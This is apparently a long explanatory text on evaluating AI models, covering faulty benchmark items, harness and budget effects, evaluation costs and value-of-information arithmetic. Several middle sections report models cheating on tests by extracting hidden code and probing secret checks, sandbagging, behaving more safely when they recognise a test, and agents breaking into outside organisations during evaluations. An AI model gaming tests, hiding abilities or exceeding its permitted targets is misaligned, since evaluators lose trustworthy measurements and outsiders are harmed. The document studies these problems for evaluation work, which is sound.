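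### Faulty items

In 2026, audits found a large share of faulty items in three of the best-known tests for advanced models. The audits used different methods to select items, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Audit | Items in the test | Items examined | Items found faulty | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (February) | 500 | 138 that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4%, or 82 | At least 16% |
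| FrontierMath (June) | 350 | The whole collection | 135 corrected and 12 removed | 42% |
| SWE-bench Pro (July) | 731 public tasks | An automated filter screened all of them, and reviewers examined the 286 it flagged | 200 according to a review with AI agents, 249 according to engineers | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, not of the whole test, and faulty problems are likely to be among those. At least six engineers examined each one. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that weren't in the problem statement, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that weren't in the statement, and another 5.1 per cent had other faults. If all 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, a model that solved 90 per cent of the sound ones would score 75 per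 cent overall.

An audit of failures can find tests that reject good work, but it is poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because bad work that is accepted is recorded as a pass. The audit of SWE-bench Pro covered both kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks to be tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In the review with agents, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

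Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks, but the agent review left only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on tasks flagged as broken in that review. Because the faults push scores both up and down, one can't correct a published score by adding back the broken share.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that a human review would follow. The final figure was higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly intact. If so, the faulty problems distorted comparisons between models less than they distorted claims about how much mathematics the models could do.

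Expert review of test items can miss many faulty ones. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, but the 500 that were kept still included at least 82 faulty ones. The second review probably found more partly because the reviewers could concentrate on problems that a good model kept getting wrong. Reviewers also disagree. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements about what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74 per cent of cases. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February and withdrew the recommendation in July.

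The clinic could have a specialist review every question the model was marked wrong on and a random sample of those it was marked right on. That would expose both correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right, except where the specialist makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

### Harness, inference budget and elicitation

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for a test of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The score measures how efficiently a model uses actions to complete the levels, compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its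 models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
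| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but nearly all of the gap is due to the harness. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is still 36 points. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

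OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's private reasoning and condensing old material instead of deleting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. The official harness at the time discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest this effect.

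ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it. A score from one can't be fairly compared with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with its developer's tools, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, which is the fair figure to compare with Sol's.

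The claim should also include the inference budget. In FrontierMath, a model may use up to a million tokens per problem and must submit its answer once it reaches 660,000. A model that runs out of tokens might have solved the problem with two million. A higher effort setting doesn't always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost about half as much as its run at medium effort and scored 24 points higher.

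Evaluators elicit a model's abilities less well when they are short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that it had narrowed its assessment of Astra and was given four business days for it. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Such haste is likely to make a model look less capable than it is, and nobody can tell from the result by how much.

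To check for these errors, a tester can run a sample of the tasks with several harnesses and budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has levelled off, a larger budget probably won't raise it, but a better harness still might. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. The tester should publish the results for every harness, because choosing the best one afterwards has the same effect as reporting the best of 30 prompts. Two Stanford researchers use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves.

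### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

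The result depends on how METR treats those attempts:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. This is too low if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks then have no data at all.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

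METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider spread than the usual rule's confidence interval, which assumes that the rule is right. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule to use. Closing the loopholes, clarifying the task instructions and rerunning the affected tasks would help more, since METR thinks the wording of instructions influences how often models cheat. METR judged the model's risk from its scores in other tests and the general trend, and concluded that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

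UK AISI found cheating in all five models it examined in its hacking tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, cheating in 7.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 14.1 per cent (67 of 475). If all 67 had been counted as honest successes, GPT-5.4's score would have been 14 percentage points too high.

UK AISI reads the transcripts by hand to prevent this, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published results. It also warns that more capable models may hide their cheating better. Two people who read the same transcripts independently can estimate how many cases they both missed. If one finds 20 cases, the other finds 16, and 12 are on both lists, the second reader caught 60 per cent of the first reader's cases. If the second reader also caught about 60 per cent of all cases, the total is about 27. The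 two readers found 24 between them, so they missed about three. The estimate is reliable only if every case is about equally easy to spot, and a well-hidden one would escape both readers.

A low rate of detected cheating is therefore ambiguous. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may well be better behaved, but it may also be better at noticing such a test, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation. METR says it could become *more* worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

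### Deliberate underperformance

A dangerous model can look safe by hiding an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. One check for this comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

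The check works less well on language models. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models instructed to do badly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are evenly spread across four positions, a model that always picks the second option scores about 25 per cent, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses. The pattern of positions can still reveal that the model is doing badly on purpose, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the pattern of a weaker one.

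Evaluators can try to bring out the hidden ability instead, by giving the model extra training on the task or adding random noise to its parameters. A jump in the score after adding noise is suspicious, since noise normally makes a model worse. If nothing changes, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have failed. Measuring how often such methods fail requires testing them on models known to be holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, training some to underperform on certain tests and giving others odd habits as decoys. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. A method that does well in such a contest can still miss a model that learned to hold back differently.

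### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

Suppose a model recognises a share q of the test cases as tests, and fails at a rate f<sub>1</sub> when it does and f<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't. If it never mistakes real work for a test, the test understates its failure rate in use by

q × (f<sub>0</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>)

Recognising test cases biases the result only if the model behaves differently in the cases it recognises. A model that recognises 60 per cent of them but behaves the same in all of them gives an unbiased result. Suppose instead that a model would normally fail 20 per cent of cases, but it recognises 10 per cent of them as tests and never fails those. Its measured failure rate would be 18 per cent, which makes it look 2 points safer than it is.

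There is plenty of evidence that models can recognise evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI results for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the rate at which the models brought it up unasked fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anyone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. But asking may itself prompt recognition that wasn't there before.

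Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each, a simple measure of the model's internal numbers helped distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. At the best layer, it ranked a random pair, one of each kind, correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measure was almost useless for predicting which outputs would show one. But a difference in internal numbers between maths problems and casual chat does not show that a model has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard detectors of this kind responded mainly to the format of the prompt.

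To find out whether such detectors work, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions, but in only 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests. They tried three families of detectors that had no information about the sign's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detector in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and each did no better than chance on at least one set. The result comes from a single model with an artificial habit, but the model relied on conspicuous cues to recognise tests, which should have made its recognition easier to detect.

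Evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test is scarcer and harder to interpret. Getting it takes the kind of intervention that cheema asked for, because if we only compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, the more blatant requests may have provoked both the remark and the refusal. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, and other results barely changed. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. The suppression also seems to have reduced the model's remarks about tests more than its unspoken recognition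 of them, so the true effect could be larger.

Other experiments also find that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Bharadwaj summarises a study in which UK AISI and the company Goodfire concluded that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that heightening a model's sense of being tested made it underperform more, except in coding tasks, where models said they would do badly and then wrote correct code. Anthropic judged that signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.8 had only modest effects on its behaviour,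 but called the trend worth watching.

Some published scores count cases in which a model both recognised a test and adjusted its response. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports Neo Research's scores for this "evaluation awareness" as 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without separate figures for recognition and adjustment, a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek's model noticed fewer tests or noticed them and didn't adjust its responses.

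On this evidence, recognising a test changes what some models do, usually making them look safer. The size of the change varies with the model and the task, so developers can't correct their own test results using the effect measured in someone else's experiment.

The clinic can run a simpler check by mixing its test questions with real patient messages, in the same format and through the same software. Doctors then mark the model's answers without knowing which questions are real. If the model does clearly better on the test questions than on real ones of the same type and difficulty, it may be treating them differently. If it does equally well on both, that is reassuring about ordinary questions, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a situation so rare that neither set includes an example.

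## What do evaluations cost, and when is another one worth its price?

Every check described so far takes time or money, and the clinic can't run them all. To choose among them, it needs to know how much time and money each one takes in total and how much the result would improve its decision about the model.

### Building the test

Before a model can take a test, someone has to write the tasks and agree on the right answers. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that this took about 12,000 hours and cost $566,296, or roughly $430 per task, for GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviewers per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage for each occupation. It leaves out the time people spent drafting the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher. The clinic can avoid much of this expense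 by using questions that patients have already sent, though doctors still have to write and check the reference answers.

The clinic may also want a *human baseline*, a measure of how well people do on the same test. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions well could be better or worse than the nurses who answer them now. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, has baselines from 24 researchers, each paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for skilled research work, this preparation alone would cost between $14,400 and $57,600. At least two people then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so a model that falls short of it may still be as good as a typical expert.

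METR used a cheaper substitute when it compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which a list of successful improvements doesn't show.

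Studies of people working with a model cost even more. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) names ethics approval, recruitment and coordination as reasons they are much slower and more expensive than fixed question sets. It suggests starting with simple interactive tasks and saving larger studies for systems that show promise. A small first study can show that people find a tool unusable, but it can't measure a modest benefit. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, which was still too few to measure one.

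### Running the model

Asking a model simple questions costs very little. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that testing six models on 84 textbook chapters took 504 runs and cost about $130 in total. Testing agents costs far more because they take many steps and process a lot of text at each one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in API fees, though its itemised prices cover only seven benchmarks and add up to $790.

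| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Highest cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified (a subset) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (reasoning with tools) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
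| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The choice of model and harness affects cost more than the choice of benchmark. One task from SWE-bench Verified cost from $0.08 to $32. These prices come from a leaderboard whose agents cost about $46,000 to run in total, although most attempted each task only once.

Longer tasks cost even more. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, and the apparent gains of two models turned out to be random noise. In September 2026, Epoch AI limited each problem to $300 or 72 hours and still spent more than $220,000 in total.

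Repeating an evaluation multiplies these prices. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass of one agent through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement between two agents takes nine passes of each, which would cost $9,000 at $500 a pass. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes of each, which would cost $36,000.

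Many evaluators therefore run each model once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, does this, as the original OSWorld did. OSWorld-Pro's creators believe that OSWorld used single runs because a run can cost thousands of dollars per model, and because results on more than 300 tasks should vary little between runs. But the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues differed by several points even on 500 tasks. A single run of each agent can show that one is 20 points ahead of another, but a 3-point lead may be due to chance.

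A larger budget for each task sometimes raises a model's score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Flash three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, it would have solved 76.1 per cent at a total cost of about $30. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4 per cent for $49. In a test of investigating security breaches, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the same model's score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. The spending at which a score levels off therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. The totals exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spent reviewing the results.

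Models keep getting cheaper to use, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that overall benchmarking costs were rising. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test on it. The paper warns that such costs shut out independent and academic testers. Private firms have taken over some of the work, but they publish only part of their data.

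### Grading and expert time

A model that grades another model's answers adds to the running cost. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared collection of test results, assumes that such a grader increases the number of tokens by 60 per cent. In the textbook tests, however, grading accounted for only $3.36 of the $130. *OSWorld-Pro* saved money by running each grader model only once, after finding that the graders' average results differed by no more than 0.6 per cent over three runs.

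Expert graders cost much more. If the clinic's doctors cost $150 an hour and spend six minutes on each answer, marking 500 answers costs $7,500. Bounding the rate of dangerous replies at 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, and marking those would cost $45,000. The fees for generating the answers would be a tiny fraction of that, so cheaper tokens would hardly affect the clinic's bill.

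Safety investigations also take expert time. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and two people spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, the labor would cost $18,000 for the first project and $36,000 for the second. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days and wrote a 91-page report, according to Platformer. They could work that quickly partly because OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of events, Fortune (2026) reports. A much larger project began in November, when the evaluation company Apollo Research agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. At the same hourly rate, their time would cost more than $600,000.

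Money doesn't always buy this expertise. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive says it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. When experts are this scarce, doing one investigation means giving up another they could have done in the same weeks.

### Access

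An outsider who can use only the public version of a model may be unable to run the test at all. When Kassianik and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the hacking challenges, it refused all 117 attempts. The run cost $1.64. Because the model refused every time, its score of zero doesn't measure whether it can hack. To measure that, the researchers would have needed the developer to relax its safeguards for them.

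For an evaluator seeking access to a developer's records, negotiating the terms and accepting limits on publication are bigger burdens than the expense. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has three levels of outside assessment. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. At the highest, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

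Two METR reviews show how much the level of access matters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on a single internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company's public risk report had understated how much its work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established that from the public report alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to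 take much of the conclusion on trust.

Developers also subsidise evaluators in kind. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing organisation AVERI likewise refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but takes credits for using their models. Refusing payment keeps an evaluator's income separate from its verdicts, but a developer could still withdraw the credits or the access. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one company.

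Evaluators also have to protect the access and information they receive. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

### Delay

A test can be cheap and still take too long. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had six models play 408 rounds of a guessing game for $363, less than a day of a researcher's time costs at commercial rates. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive model and finished in under four hours, while Grok 4.6 cost about 40 per cent less but took 25 hours. Running the six models one after another would take three days, and the paper reports that the project was limited by elapsed time rather than money.

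Delay leaves a clinic's patients without a useful tool. It can also lose a developer sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, so evaluators can get too little time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra. Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign are expected to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as well as adequate access, staff, engineering support and computing power, including enough for long and repeated runs.

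Waiting for a better test has a drawback even when nobody is in a hurry to release anything, because the result may be out of date when it arrives. This happened with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Harm to outsiders

Realistic tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. This happened in UK AISI's hacking test, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt protects outsiders, but it also leaves less evidence about what the models can do, which is a further harm from the original mistake.

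The attack on Hugging Face also began as an internal test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days and that credentials on four other platforms were compromised. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first sign of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Fortune (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power worth between $4 million and $15 million to analyse the incident, though the company may have diverted it from other work rather than paid extra. Hugging Face also had to investigate, which took staff time and caused disruption.

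METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. But a tester who leaves the risk of such an accident out of the budget will underestimate the cost of a realistic test. A 1 per cent chance of doing $5 million of damage adds $50,000 to the expected cost, and it may be worth spending much of that to isolate the test from the internet.

### The value of information

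The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a test result before deciding. It equals the expected gain from the best choice after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results, minus the expected gain from the best choice available now. A test is worth running if this difference outweighs the test's total expense, delay and expected harm.

Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's model has a new version and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is defective. Releasing a good version would gain $200,000, releasing a defective one would lose $1 million, and withholding it would gain nothing. The expected value of releasing it without a test is

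0.8 × $200,000 − 0.2 × $1,000,000 = −$40,000

The company should therefore withhold it. A perfect test would let the company release the version whenever it was good. That is worth 0.8 × $200,000, or $160,000, which is the most that any test of this version can be worth.

Now suppose the test passes 10 per cent of defective versions and fails 10 per cent of good ones. The version is good and passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it is defective and passes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the company releases it only after a pass, the expected gain is

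0.72 × $200,000 − 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $124,000

Releasing the model after it fails the test would lose money on average, so the company withholds it. Without the test the company would have gained nothing, so the test is worth $124,000. Perfect knowledge would be worth $36,000 more, because the test's false passes lose $20,000 and its false alarms lose $16,000.

### What a second test adds

A second test of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, is worth much less. If both tests give the same result, the second doesn't change the decision. If their results differ, they cancel out and the chance of a defect is back at 20 per cent, where withholding the version is better than releasing it by $40,000. The second test therefore improves the decision only when the version passes the first test and fails the second. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2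 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the second test adds 0.09 × $40,000, or $3,600.

The company can save a little by running the second test only if the version passes the first, which happens 74 per cent of the time. It could then pay up to about $4,900 for the second test, but delay could still make the test a bad purchase. If the $200,000 comes in evenly over a year and the company can't recover any weeks it loses, each week's delay costs about $2,500 on average, after allowing for the chance that the version is never released. The delay from a two-week test would therefore cost more than the test is worth, even if the test itself were free.

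A second test that repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing, because it always gives the same result. The company would do better to improve the first test. If checking the reference answers and the grader halved both error rates, to 5 per cent, the test's value would rise from $124,000 to $142,000. That $18,000 gain is five times what the independent second test adds.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

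The $124,000 figure depends on the 20 per cent chance of a defect, which is a judgement. The table shows how the value of testing changes with that chance if the gains, losses and error rates stay the same.

| Chance of a defect before testing | Best choice without a test | Value of one test | Value of two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | $0 | $14,240 |
| 10% | Release | $72,000 | $79,200 |
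| 20% | Withhold | $124,000 | $127,600 |
| 40% | Withhold | $68,000 | $93,200 |
| 70% | Withhold | $0 | $41,600 |

An optimist who starts at 2 per cent would release the version even after it failed one test, and a pessimist who starts at 70 per cent would withhold it even after it passed one. A single test would change neither decision, so neither of them has reason to pay for it. Two independent tests are worth something to both, because two failures would persuade the optimist to withhold the version and two passes would persuade the pessimist to release it. When a developer and its critics disagree this much, several weak tests run one at a time may never settle the dispute, since each side can dismiss each result. It makes more sense for them to agree beforehand on evidence strong enough to change either side's mind.

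### When the harm could be catastrophic

If the loss from a defective version rises above $7.2 million, the company should withhold the version even after it passes the test, which makes that test worthless on its own. If the loss is $10 billion, the company should release the version only if the chance of a defect is below about 1 in 50,000. Passing five such tests would be enough if the tests were independent. But if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that all five would miss the defect for the same reason, the chance of a defect after five passes is still about 1 in 2,400, some 20 times too high. The decision then depends almost entirely on the small probability of that shared failure, which nobody can measure, and a slightly different guess can reverse the decision.

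Averages can also mislead. A company that makes hundreds of small decisions can expect its gains to make up for its losses, but not if one loss would bankrupt it. Profits from other patients also can't compensate someone who has died. To include that death in the calculation, someone has to put a price on it, and people who agree about every probability may still disagree about the price, or about whether there should be one.

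### When someone else bears the harm

Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the $1 million loss, and patients and clinics would bear the rest. Releasing the version without a test would then gain the company $140,000 on average, even though it would cost everyone together $40,000. With the test, the company would gain $142,000. The test is therefore worth only $2,000 to the company, which decides whether to buy it, although it is worth $124,000 to everyone together. If the company bore none of the loss, the test would be worth nothing to it.

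This also applies to tests that endanger outsiders. If Hugging Face pays for most of the damage from an OpenAI test, OpenAI has less reason to spend money on containment than if it had to pay for the damage itself. Liability can strengthen that reason by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. It works poorly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Thresholds and testing duties

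People often respond to these problems by replacing the calculation with rules. A threshold, such as the clinic's limit of 1 dangerous reply in 1,000, sets what is unacceptable without putting a price on each injury. A minimum testing duty requires certain tests before release, whatever the developer thinks they are worth. In the last example, a rule against releasing any version that hasn't passed the test would turn an expected loss of $40,000 for everyone together into a gain of $124,000, before the cost of the test. The regulator wouldn't have to know what the company privately believed about its model.

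Setting rules still requires judgement. Whoever chooses a limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 has weighed injuries against useful answers, even without writing down a monetary value. A fixed duty can also be wasteful for low-risk uses, so it should grow with the possible harm.

If the law simply required two tests, a developer could comply by running the same test twice and would learn almost nothing from the second. A useful legal duty therefore has to address the independence of the tests and the time and access that evaluators get. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive promised in September. The EU code goes further than most voluntary promises because its signatories agree to have independent outsiders test their riskiest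 models, with some exceptions. But adequate time and access depend on the risk and the method, so someone still has to judge them case by case.

Even if the clinic has already decided not to deploy a model above its limit, it can still use the value of information to choose between getting another 1,000 answers marked and spending a week checking the reference answers. It needs only a rough idea of how likely each is to change the decision.

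## How can fewer runs support the same conclusion?

If eight models have all answered a question correctly, a ninth probably will too, so marking its answer adds almost no information. Evaluators can avoid some of this waste by choosing questions more carefully, dropping weak models early, ending runs whose outcome is already clear, or stopping the whole test once the evidence is strong enough. The savings can be large, but several of these methods assume that a new model will behave like older ones, an assumption a full test doesn't need.

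### Choosing informative questions

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates a test-taker's ability from the particular questions they get right. In the common two-parameter version, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats as a foundation for testing AI agents, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

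Here b is the question's *difficulty*, the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. The other number, a, is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply that chance rises with ability near b. Suppose one model's ability is half a unit above b and another's is half a unit below. If a is 2, they succeed 73 and 27 per cent of the time, so the question separates them well. If a is 0.5, they succeed 56 and 44 per cent of the time.

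The information a question gives about a model's ability is a<sup>2</sup>P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when P is 50 per cent. At the same discrimination, a question that the model gets right 95 per cent of the time gives about a fifth as much information, so it takes about five such questions to replace one that the model gets right half the time. To build a short test, an evaluator runs a range of models on the full test, estimates the discrimination a and difficulty b of every question, and keeps the questions that give the most information about models of the expected ability.

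Estimating a and b reliably takes results from hundreds or thousands of models, according to *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026). Also, the information from separate questions can be summed only if ability is the sole reason that results on them are correlated. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* points out that this isn't true of real tests, and reduces the total by a correction factor, much as the design effect does for related questions.

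Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, a simpler rule that needs no fitting. On seven agent benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings (1 means the same order), and the lowest correlation was 0.87. With random subsets of the same size, the correlation could drop to 0.54.

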